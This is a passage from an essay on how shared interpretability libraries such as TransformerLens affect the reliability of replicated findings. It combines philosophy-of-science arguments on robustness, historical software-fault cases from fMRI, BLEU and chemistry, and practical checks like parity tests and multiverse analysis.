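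The probability of a flaw also depends on the claim. If two labs load GPT-2 with the old TransformerLens loader, its weight processing could lead both to the same wrong conclusion about an angle between residual stream vectors, but not about an attention pattern.

### Which explanations does the new result rule out?

Philosophers of science usually study agreement between methods under the name "robustness". Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes how scientists use several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. A result is robust if it stays the same across these methods. If each of *n* methods independently misleads us with probability *p*, all of them mislead us with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.1, this is 1% for two methods and 0.1% for three.

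Wimsatt calls agreement without this independence pseudorobustness. Suppose five labs use the old TransformerLens loader to measure the cosine between two GPT-2 vectors, and centring has changed it from 0.79 to −0.50, as in the earlier three-number example. All five would report −0.50. If the question is about the published weights, centring is as likely to have misled all five labs as any one of them.

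Wimsatt's condition may be too strict. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that the condition doesn't fit some of the best examples in science. In 1827 Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He then tried pollen from other plants, followed by inorganic powders, and saw the same motion. These experiments shared the water and much of the apparatus, so their possible errors were far from independent. They were still valuable because each one eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. The other pollens ruled out the unusual shape of the first plant's grains as the cause, and the inorganic powders ruled out a vital force in living matter.

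Schupbach counts a new test as usefully different if the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will appear again and a rival that has not been ruled out predicts that it will not. If the result does appear, the favoured hypothesis gains support, and how much depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

Suppose several TransformerLens studies find that two residual stream vectors in GPT-2 point in opposite directions. We give a 60% probability that the vectors are opposed in the published model, 30% that they only look opposed because of centring, a TransformerLens default, and 10% that something else explains the result, such as an odd choice of prompts. Another TransformerLens study on the same prompts would find opposed vectors in all three cases, so it would leave the 60% unchanged. An nnsight study of the original weights would find them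 only in the first and third cases, so finding them would raise the probability to 60/70, or 86%. If we had started with 2% for centring and 88% for the vectors being opposed in the published model, the same finding would have raised the probability only to 90%.

nnsight and TransformerLens both depend on PyTorch and on the weights and settings that Hugging Face hosts, so they fall short of Wimsatt's independence. On Schupbach's account this doesn't matter here, because the rival under test is centring. It would matter if the rival were a mistake in the published settings, like the wrong attention scale in Gemma 2 9B, which both libraries inherited.

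This approach is limited because someone has to suspect a bug before they can design a test for it. Replacing the whole library partly avoids this problem, since it removes every fault specific to that library, including the unknown ones. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines other limits, but for agreement between theoretical models, whereas measurements on a trained network are closer to Brown's experiments.

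### Can one instrument be better than two?

It seems obvious that two instruments should give stronger evidence than one instrument used twice. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, challenge this with a simple model. A reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one ignores the truth and says "yes" at random with probability α. Let ρ be the probability that an instrument is reliable. The likelihood ratios for two positive reports are

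two instruments: [(ρ + α(1 − ρ)) / (α(1 − ρ))]²

one instrument used twice: (ρ + α²(1 − ρ)) / (α²(1 − ρ))

Suppose an instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable (ρ = 0.3), and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time (α = 0.2). Two positive results then have a likelihood ratio of 11.7 if they come from the same instrument and 9.9 if they come from two different ones. An unreliable instrument would give two positives only 4% of the time, so two positives from the same instrument are good evidence that it is reliable, which supports both results. Using one instrument gives stronger evidence whenever (1 − α)(1 − ρ) is more than one half.

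Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. He imagines computing a correlation in the statistics program R and then running the same command again. The second answer will match the first even if the data are useless for the question. He therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source has a fixed bias towards "yes" or "no". With the same ρ and α, one report has a ratio of 3.1. A second report leaves the ratio at 3.1 if it comes from the same source and raises it to 9.9 if it comes from a separate one.

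Claveau's version describes a library default better, because centring always subtracts the mean and a wrong rotary base gives the same wrong angles on every run. Hartmann and Bovens's version would fit a random fault, such as a program occasionally mixing up the texts in a batch. Two matching runs would then be evidence that no mix-up had occurred. Repeated agreement therefore suggests a sound tool if a flawed one would be erratic, but it can suggest a flawed tool if, as in the worked example, the flawed one would be more consistent than the sound one.

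Most replications fall between Claveau's two extremes. One of his examples is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Claveau argues that repeating it with the same equipment would have persuaded few people. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN with a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector. Similarly, if two labs write their own analysis code but load the same published SAE, the second lab could reveal a fault in the first lab's code but not one in the SAE.

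In Claveau's model of such partial independence, more independence usually strengthens the evidence. The exceptions arise only when we think a source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. For example, suppose we think a source is 95% likely to be unreliable and, if so, 90% likely to be biased towards "yes". Two positives have a likelihood ratio of 1.059 if the sources are fully dependent, 1.050 if they are slightly independent, and 1.120 if they are fully independent. In all three cases, the positives provide almost no evidence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent measure of independence and disappear with a better one. The debate matters little for TransformerLens or nnsight, since people would not use a library they thought was 82% likely to be unreliable.

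### Shared steps that may or may not matter

Stegenga and Menon examine where lines of evidence share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, microscopists using both electron and light microscopes saw a structure in several species of bacteria, which they named the mesosome. Most biologists now think it was an artefact of sample preparation. Although the microscopes differed, much of the evidence depended on a shared technique.

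A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on a shared step. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein, and that this protein could have caused the transformation. The criticism was reasonable, but Avery's conclusion was right.

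Stegenga and Menon point out that almost all evidence shares some background assumptions, but that only the doubtful ones are a problem, since a practically certain assumption has no effect on the calculation. For two interpretability labs, sharing a library's code for a model released last week is therefore a bigger concern than both relying on PyTorch to multiply matrices. Stegenga and Menon also show that results from separate methods can fail to strengthen each other even when the methods have no step in common. In one of their examples, two clues each make it more likely that a murderer comes from La Jolla, but few suspects from La Jolla match both clues, so together the clues suggest that the murderer comes from somewhere else. They do not claim that such cases are common.

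Evidence from two results is also easier to lose when both depend on the same library. In *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, Staley (2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well a claim about the evidence survives if an assumption behind it turns out to be wrong. If a bug in TransformerLens invalidates one lab's result, a second result from nnsight can still support the hypothesis, while a second result from TransformerLens may have to be discarded too.

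A second TransformerLens result still adds some evidence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a paper about agreement between theoretical models, argues that confidence can increase without full independence, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. In the worked example, the second result raises the figure from 4.3 to 6.2 despite the shared tool. Multiplying 4.3 by itself to get 18.6 would wrongly treat the two results as fully independent.

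### The case for shared code

The example has so far assumed that every tool is equally likely to be flawed, but a shared library is less likely to be flawed than a private script because more people use it and report bugs. A script that one student wrote for one paper may have no other users. The wrong constants for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B seem to have stayed in TransformerLens for only days or weeks, whereas in a private script they could have stayed until the project ended.

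Suppose a shared library has a 2% probability of a relevant flaw and each private script has a 10% probability. Two positive results from the shared library then have a likelihood ratio of 21.7, compared with 18.6 for two from private scripts. If private scripts are flawed 20% of the time, their ratio drops to 9. Two results from the shared library are stronger evidence than two from scripts with a 10% flaw rate as long as the library's own rate is below about 2.5%, a quarter of the scripts' rate. That is plausible for a popular function on GPT-2, but less so for a model that the developers added recently.

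Shared code also removes accidental differences. If two labs write their own hooks and disagree, they may have read the residual stream on different sides of a layer, or only one of them may have added a start token, and finding the cause could take weeks. With the same library and settings, a disagreement is more likely to come from something interesting, such as the prompts. Because the library saves time, the second lab can also test more prompts and models, as the Amsterdam team did when it repeated the study of copied and recalled facts.

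These arguments are strongest for the first and second studies of a question. By the third, separate code may have the advantage, even if it is more likely to be flawed. In the earlier example of a library with a 2% flaw rate, a third positive report from the same library raises the ratio from 21.7 to 24.9. A positive report from a private script with a 20% flaw rate raises it to 65 instead. The script adds more because the remaining doubt is mostly about the library, and the script has different flaws.

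### Do separately written programs fail independently?

That calculation assumes that a fault in the private script is unrelated to any fault in the library. Safety engineers once relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input is tiny.

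Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students had to work alone but could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

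Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new random inputs and compared its 241 output values per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

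Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the joint failures did not come from students at one university having learned the same habits. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. Another Virginia version failed only 71 times, and two Irvine versions both failed on all 71 of those inputs.

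Some of the causes were ordinary misunderstandings. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can compute the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases on a computer. Knight and Leveson had given everyone the same function for comparing numbers at limited precision, because rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier experiment. The function removed those false alarms, but by their account its reduced precision was part of the reason comparing cosines went wrong.

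In Knight and Leveson's tables, an average version of the program failed on 702 inputs per million, so two copies of it would fail together on all 702. An average pair of different versions failed together on about 13, whereas independence would have predicted 0.4. Writing the programs separately therefore removed about 98% of the joint failures, but the remaining ones were still about 36 times as common as independence implied.

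Two programs that fail on the same input may also give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 values was wrong, so comparing the programs' answers could have revealed some of the joint failures. But for a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether a head copies names, two wrong answers are always the same.

Knight and Leveson tested one problem, using programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. Given these limits, they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments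 cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

Interpretability researchers who write their own code face some of the same traps as the students. Anyone can read a stream one layer too late, put padding on the wrong side, or scale an SAE's input twice. Suppose that when one of two separately built tools has a flaw, the other has a 50% chance of having the same one. In the original example, with a 10% flaw rate, two positive reports would then have a likelihood ratio of 9.8, closer to the 6.2 for a shared tool than to the 18.6 for independent ones.

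The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be that separate versions were expensive to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. A coding agent could now rewrite a lab's analysis without TransformerLens in an afternoon. But if two labs use the same agent, or if the agent learned to write hooks from TransformerLens code, their versions could easily contain the same mistake.

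## What happened in other fields when shared software was checked?

Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes although they wrote their programs separately. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in brain imaging, where most researchers use SPM, FSL or AFNI. Different groups develop these three packages, but all three turned out to rely on the same questionable statistical assumptions.

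### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task. Analysis software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for activity related to the task. With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of 5%, about 5,000 would look active by chance, so researchers need to correct for the number of tests.

In cluster inference, a popular correction, the researcher marks every voxel whose p-value is below a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. The software then keeps only groups of adjacent marked voxels that are larger than chance should produce. If the method works, only 5% of analyses with no real effect will report any clusters.

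Calculating what chance would produce requires a model of how noise in one voxel relates to noise in its neighbours. The standard methods assumed that the correlation falls with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, but in real scans the curve has a much longer tail. If the correlation is 0.5 at 5 mm, it falls to 0.002 at 15 mm on a Gaussian curve, but only to 0.125 on a curve that halves every 5 mm. Noise with a long tail therefore forms large clusters more often than a Gaussian curve implies. The methods also wrongly assumed that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain.

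Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the packages on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They invented task timings and ran 3 million group analyses as if the people had performed the tasks, so any activity the software found was false. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but it reached 70% with some combinations of package and settings. The inflated rates were confined to tests on clusters of voxels, and the packages were conservative when they tested each voxel separately.

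Comparing the packages with each other would have been a poor way to find this fault. If SPM, FSL and AFNI had all reported the same false cluster, a reader might have counted that as three confirmations.

One package also had an ordinary bug. AFNI's 3dClustSim, which calculates the minimum size for a cluster, set that minimum too low. Eklund and his co-authors came across the bug while testing the packages. The developers fixed it in May 2015, after 15 years, according to The Register (2016). But the repaired program still gave too many false positives, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Reproducible Neuroscience, so the shared assumptions remained a problem.

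### Was the test itself sound?

The audit itself also relied on software defaults. Before comparing people, the software resamples each scan to a common grid, and Eklund and his co-authors kept the default spacing of 2 mm. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) note that cluster inference depends heavily on this setting. Some of the original scans had voxels of about 35 cubic millimetres, so resampling to 8 cubic millimetres produced more than four voxels for each original one.

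Other critics objected that the invented tasks had the same timings for everyone, so some of the "false" activity might have been a real response that many people shared. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) repeated the analyses with two invented tasks and with timings that varied from person to person, and the false-positive rates did not fall.

They did find some signal in scans they had assumed contained none. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data instead of assuming a curve, had worked well for comparing two groups but sometimes failed for a single group, especially with scans from Oulu in Finland. Part of the cause was a signal from large veins that happened to line up with the invented tasks in many people. This signal cancels out when two groups are compared. The permutation test gave the expected rate once a program had removed such artefacts,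 although for Oulu the researchers first had to retrain the program on hand-labelled examples from ten people. FSL's standard method still did not give the expected rate after the same cleaning.

Several groups, including the maintainers of AFNI, have since reproduced parts of the audit using the same scans and the original processing scripts. That would be weak confirmation if the scripts were wrong, but the AFNI maintainers had good reason to look for a mistake.

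### From 40,000 papers to 2,500

The 2016 paper stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". According to Discover's article *Cluster Failure*, Nichols later explained that 40,000 was the total number of fMRI studies, not the number that were invalid. The authors filed a correction and published it in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog. It replaces the figure with "a number of fMRI studies" and says that the main effect may be on weakly significant results.

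In 2018 they roughly estimated from the literature that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI publications had used the standard methods with the threshold of 0.01, the most problematic setting. That is a sixteenth of the original number. It is still a count of exposed papers, and many of their findings may be correct.

The share of reported effects that are false depends on the false-positive rate, how many of the tested effects are real, and how often studies detect the real ones. Suppose half the effects that researchers look for are real, and a study detects a real effect 80% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, about 6% of the reported effects would be false. At 30% the share would be 27%, and at 70%, the worst rate, it would be 47%, though nobody could tell from the papers alone which effects were false.

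Eklund and colleagues distinguish a robust true positive, which stays significant under better methods, from a fragile one, which is real but loses significance. A false positive may also lose significance, so reanalysis alone cannot distinguish it from a fragile true positive. Most papers cannot be reanalysed anyway because the researchers never archived the data. Eklund and colleagues therefore offer only rules of thumb. They advise readers to be very sceptical of a cluster that barely passed at the 0.01 threshold, and more so of results with no correction, but say that large clusters with very small p-values could well survive.

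AFNI's maintainers argue in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) that the typical inflation was much smaller than the original paper's highest figures, and they call its conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They were defending their own software, but the correction and the later count support their criticism of how the paper presented the problem. The 2018 analyses still support the audit's finding that the problem existed. AFNI has since added a permutation test, so all three packages now offer one.

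### Seventy teams with the same scans

An audit of one method does not show how much the other choices in an analysis matter. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region was active.

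No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and they gave different answers to several questions. Some of the disagreement arose late in the analysis, since teams could produce very similar brain maps and still reach different conclusions after applying their thresholds. Combining the maps across teams gave a clearer consensus than the yes-or-no answers did.

If all 70 teams had used one script with its default settings, they would have agreed perfectly, and nobody would have learned how fragile some of the answers were. Results from different software do sometimes agree, though. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* reports one such case, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

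### One metric with many settings

Machine translation researchers had the opposite problem, because they shared the name of a measurement but not the code for it. The BLEU score, usually given on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human reference translation. The score depends on what counts as a word. Suppose a program writes "a rich-text file" and the reference has "a rich-text format". Two of the three words match if "rich-text" counts as one word, but three of the four match if it counts as two, so the same translation scores higher.

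Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, noticed the problem partly by accident, when an early version of his workflow altered the reference text and changed his scores by half a point. He then scored one translation system's output using different ways of preparing the text.

| Preparation of the text | German to English | English to Turkish | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
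| Common tokenizer, run by the user | 31.2 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| The scoring script's own tokenizer | 33.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Rare words replaced by a placeholder | 31.4 | 20.6 | 25.4 |

The scores for German to English differ by 1.8 points, leaving out the last row, which represents a mistake researchers could easily make. Across the 12 language directions Post tested, the average difference was around 1 point, more than the improvement many papers report. Scores can't simply be converted from one setting to another, because the scoring script's tokenizer raises the score for Turkish and lowers it for Finnish.

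Post also tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used, but he could not be sure for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He did not estimate how many papers had drawn a wrong conclusion. Comparisons within a paper should be fairly safe if the researchers scored every system in the same way, but a new system's score may not be comparable with one copied from another paper.

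Post's remedy was more shared software. A program called SacreBLEU downloads the reference translations itself, so that users can't alter them, and prints a short line recording every setting and its version number. He modeled this on the field of parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, where researchers had used one scoring program for almost thirty years. Some of that program's rules were arbitrary, such as whether to count punctuation, but they were the same for everybody. A bug in SacreBLEU would now affect far more papers than the half-point error in Post's workflow could, although the version number would help people find those papers.

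Summarization research uses a related metric, ROUGE, and the software used to compute it was often wrong. In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications and concluded that thousands of papers had used nonstandard ROUGE packages with defects that produce incorrect scores. Most papers also omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. He could not measure the overall harm because researchers rarely cite the software they use, so readers cannot tell correct scores from incorrect ones.

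### Files in the wrong order

In 2019, a group at the University of Hawaii found that Python scripts used by many chemists gave different results for the same calculation on different operating systems. Chemists used the scripts, which Patrick Willoughby, Thomas Hoye and a colleague had published in 2014, to help identify molecules by comparing their measured nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals with those calculated for a proposed structure. The group discovered the problem while working on compounds from a cyanobacterium.

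The scripts matched files from two sets of calculations correctly only if the computer listed both sets in the same order. Python's file-listing function does not guarantee any order. Some operating systems happened to sort the names and others did not.

A molecule can take several shapes, and its calculated signal is an average weighted by how common each shape is. Suppose 90% of the molecules have a shape with a signal at 170, and 10% have a shape with a signal at 180. The correct average is 171, but if the script swaps the weights, the result is 179. The actual errors were smaller, but a chemist choosing between two similar structures may rely on small differences.

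Sorting the files fixed the problem. Press reports treated the around 150 papers that had cited the scripts as possibly affected. However, a citation does not mean that someone ran the scripts, or ran them on a computer that listed the files in the wrong order. There seems to be no published count of the structures that chemists had to revise.

### A result that depended on Keras

Machine learning researchers have had the same difficulty when moving between libraries. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers on 12 tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways, such as adding longer numbers than any in the training data. By varying the model's design, they raised average accuracy from 0.137 for the ordinary transformer to 0.527 for the best version.

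They had started from a standard implementation built on the library Keras and left its other settings alone. When they rewrote the model in another library, Flax, some of the results did not reappear. The new version used different random starting weights and put layer normalization in a different place:

Keras version: *x*_next = LN(*x* + Attention(*x*))

Flax version: *x*_next = *x* + Attention(LN(*x*))

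After they changed these details to match the Keras version, they could reproduce the results. They describe the size of the effect as surprising, but they do not give figures for the failed runs, name the tasks, or separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the normalization.

The Keras results were not wrong. They described a transformer with particular defaults, which most readers would have taken for transformers in general.

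Random variation can hide or imitate such an effect. On the task of repeating a sequence twice, one of the models averaged an accuracy of 0.283, but its best run reached 0.683. Someone who trained the Flax version only once and got a poor result could easily have blamed the random seed.

### How people found the faults, and how much harm they counted

| Case | What the studies shared | How the fault came to light | Size | Papers exposed | Conclusions known to have changed |
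|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in fMRI | Assumptions behind three packages | Data with no real effect | Up to 70% false positives instead of 5% | About 2,500 at the worst setting | No count |
| AFNI bug | One program | While testing the packages | Not separated here from the wider problem | Unknown | No count |
| BLEU | A name, with varying settings | Partly by chance, then by rescoring one system | Up to 1.8 points | Unknown | No count |
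| ROUGE | Defective scoring packages | Review of papers and software | Varies by package | Thousands | No count |
| NMR scripts | One set of scripts | Different answers on different computers | Varies by molecule | About 150 papers cited the scripts | No count |
| Small transformers | Keras defaults | Rewriting the model in Flax | No figures given | Unknown | Some results failed to reappear |

No single kind of check would have caught all of these faults. Rewriting the software exposed the Keras defaults, but comparing SPM with another package would not have exposed its assumption about noise if both packages shared it. Testing on null data exposed that assumption, but would not have helped with BLEU, whose settings are all legitimate. The chemists needed only a second computer to find their fault, but could have kept missing it if everyone in the group had owned the same kind.

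The Stanford comment calls it "bracing" that the field took more than twenty years to find the flaws in common fMRI methods. Part of the delay was inattention, since Eklund and his colleagues had published similar results years before the 2016 paper made headlines. Large public collections of scans made the full test possible.

The missing counts in the last column do not mean that the harm was small. Checking a conclusion takes the original data, the settings and someone willing to redo the analysis, whereas anybody can count citations. The number of exposed papers is therefore the easiest figure to publish, but people can misread it, as happened with the 40,000 fMRI studies. A count of papers that used a faulty release of TransformerLens would be just as easy to misread unless someone also reran the experiments.

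### Would interpretability researchers find a fault sooner?

Like these fields, interpretability has many users sharing a few packages, and papers that leave out settings. It has a large advantage over brain imaging because its object of study does not change. Two labs can download identical weights for GPT-2 Small, give the model the same prompt and expect the same activations up to rounding. No brain scanner can repeat a measurement that exactly, and a volunteer who repeats a task has learned from the first attempt.

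Interpretability experiments are also easier to repeat than fMRI experiments. A researcher can often rerun a patching experiment on a small model in minutes, while an fMRI group that had lost its old scans would have to recruit new volunteers. Many of the questions that can no longer be answered about the 2,500 fMRI papers could be answered about interpretability papers if their prompts and code were public.

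This advantage applies to only part of the work. Training an SAE is closer to the Keras case, since the outcome depends on starting weights and other settings, and a large SAE can be expensive to retrain. Researchers also can't determine from the exact activations alone what a latent represents or whether a head really copies names. As in brain imaging, they have no reference answer to check against.

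Problems can also persist when checking for them is quick. Recomputing a BLEU score takes seconds if the translations are available, but papers had reported incompatible scores for about 16 years before Post measured the differences.

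## How can a researcher test whether a finding depends on the library?

Most checks that would expose a library fault in an interpretability result take little effort, at least on a small model. The table lists six, ranging from a few minutes of note-taking to rewriting the experiment.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record versions and settings | Bugs that someone has already reported in that release | Bugs nobody has reported |
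| 2. Compare the model with its reference | Errors in the library's version of the model | Errors in the reference, or in the researcher's own analysis |
| 3. Rerun without weight processing | Results that depend on folding or centring | Faults present in both runs, such as a wrong hook point |
| 4. Vary the defaults together | Results that hold only under some settings | Faults present under every setting |
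| 5. Run the method where the answer is known | Methods that find structure everywhere, and some indexing mistakes | Faults specific to the real model |
| 6. Repeat the result in different code | Faults in the first library's own code | Whatever the two libraries share |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), for example, describes GPT-2 Small as solving the John-and-Mary task in steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and "name mover" heads output the name that remains. Suppose a lab using TransformerLens reports that head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, is a name mover. Three predictions follow from that claim. At the end of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head should attend mainly to "Mary". Its output should raise the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". Replacing that output with its value from a prompt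 about other people should lower the logit difference.

### Write down what ran

Nadaf gives a useful record for the experiments with reward-lens: Transformers 4.46.x, PyTorch 2.5.x, the 16-bit number format bfloat16, one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and random seeds of 0. The last part of a version number is also worth including, because the rotary fix for Llama 3.1 came between TransformerLens 2.8.0 and 2.8.1.

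For TransformerLens, the record should also include the start-token setting, the hook names and the weight processing. In version 3, the loading line alone doesn't show whether the weights were processed. Reading the settings from the loaded model is safer than reading them from the script, because the old loader skips steps that a model doesn't support.

Recording the library version lets other people look it up, though the record doesn't find errors by itself. For the name mover, a TransformerLens version older than 2.2.0 would be a warning sign, since that release rewrote the GPT-2 code to match Hugging Face's. The lab can't test whether its finding depends on the library until it can reproduce its own number in the recorded environment.

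### Compare the model with its reference

A parity test gives the same tokens to the library's model and to the reference, usually Hugging Face's, and looks at the largest difference between their outputs. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends 32-bit numbers and the plain "eager" version of attention on both sides, with weight processing off at first. It gives these limits for the largest difference:

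| Precision and attention code | Ordinary rounding |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager | Usually below 0.00005; 0.0001 or more is suspicious |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's faster attention | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager | Below 0.01 |

A small bug can cause differences below these limits, and rounding can occasionally cause differences above them. To tell the two apart, the researcher can run both models at 64-bit precision. The extra 29 binary digits should shrink rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million, while an error caused by a bug stays the same size. To locate a bug, the researcher compares the models stage by stage until their values differ. For example, if the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the library may be using the wrong number of key-value heads.

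The guide advises starting with a single token, because most faults in new code show up there. But with one token, each head's attention weight is 1 regardless of the queries and keys, so the test cannot reveal a wrong attention scale or rotary base. The guide ranks rotary mismatches as the most frequent cause in its list. The test therefore needs prompts at least as long as those in the experiment, with the same batching and padding.

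Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, ran a parity test on activations instead of outputs. The study compared directions for 21 emotions across twelve models, using TransformerLens for eight and plain Hugging Face hooks for four. To make sure the split didn't matter, Jeong extracted the directions from Llama 3.2 3B both ways. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.999998.

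That is good agreement, but cosine similarity can miss some differences. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine can still differ by 0.2%, and a library that doubled every activation would score 1. Agreement was also easier to get on Llama, which uses RMSNorm, so TransformerLens's default processing does not change its residual stream. The same test on GPT-2 could have failed because the default processing centres the residual stream, even with no bug in either library.

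For the name mover, the lab should compare log-probabilities, since centring the unembedding shifts the raw logits. It should also compare the head's attention pattern. If the largest difference were 0.001 and stayed at 0.001 in 64-bit precision, there would be a bug, but it would be too small to overturn the finding that the head adds 2 to a logit difference. If the head gave "Mary" 0.6 of its attention in TransformerLens and 0.2 in Hugging Face's model, the lab would have to withdraw the claim until it knew why.

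### What the libraries already check

nnterp does not always run all of its load-time tests. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, it checks attention only if the user has asked for access to attention probabilities, and it skips some other tests if the user delays loading the weights. nnterp also warns the user when the installed combination of nnsight and Transformers is untested, and it provides a command to test that combination.

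These tests mostly check that nnterp has found the right place in the model, and they don't compare the values there with a reference. With the wrong attention scale in Gemma 2 9B, every attention pattern would still have had the right shape and summed to one. According to the documentation, a model may also change its attention probabilities after nnterp reads them.

TransformerLens 3.0 came with a larger verification suite. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* lists its phases. The first compares the new loader, called the bridge, with the Hugging Face model. The second compares the bridge with the old loader using raw weights in both, and the third repeats this with processed weights. In the fourth, GPT-2 Medium scores the legibility of text the model writes. Two optional phases turn on the processing steps one at a time and in combination.

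The results go into a public table, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, with a status and a date for each model. By default, the tool selects the ten most downloaded unverified models of each architecture, so obscure models may wait a long time. Before relying on an entry, a researcher should find out which phases ran. One option, listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*, leaves out the Hugging Face reference. This halves the memory that the first phase needs, but the phase then no longer tests parity. Non-transformer architectures, such as state-space models, can skip phases or the whole tool.

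### Switch the weight processing off

TransformerLens's integration tests use several versions of each test model, in what the project calls a "four-quadrant test matrix". A lab can copy this arrangement.

| Version | Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Raw | Should match Hugging Face |
| Bridge in compatibility mode | Processed | Should match the old loader's defaults |
| Bridge in compatibility mode with `no_processing=True` | Raw, with the old hook names | Separates hook faults from processing faults |
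| Old loader, with and without processing | Both | Reference for the others |

A lab would run its analysis on the second and third versions and compare the quantities that processing should not change, such as attention patterns, neuron activations and patching scores based on logit differences. If one of them differs by more than rounding error, the lab can turn on one processing step at a time until the difference appears. It would need to reload the model before each attempt.

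The name mover's attention to "Mary" and its patching score should be the same in both versions, and a change in either would count against the finding. Centring is supposed to change the norm of the residual stream, so a difference there would not count against it. Zeroing the head could also give different results in the two versions because of the value bias, so the lab should instead replace the head's output with its output on another prompt.

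Mixture-of-experts models can fail this test without a bug. The limit of 0.01 for 16-bit numbers applies to the largest logit error, but the figure TransformerLens gives for Mixtral, 0.002, is a standard deviation. If the errors followed a bell curve, the largest among Mixtral's 32,000 logits would typically be about four standard deviations, or 0.008, and a few tokens sent to different experts could make it larger. A researcher can raise the precision and check whether both runs chose the same experts.

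### Vary the defaults together

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of settings and reports all the results. Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss settings that matter only in combination. These invented numbers show how much the logit difference falls when the lab replaces the name mover's output:

| | Replaced with its mean | Replaced with its value from another prompt |
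|---|---|---|
| With a start token | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Without a start token | 1.7 | 0.1 |

A lab that started from the top left and changed one setting at a time would get 2.3 and 1.7 and call the result robust, because it would never run the combination in which the effect disappears.

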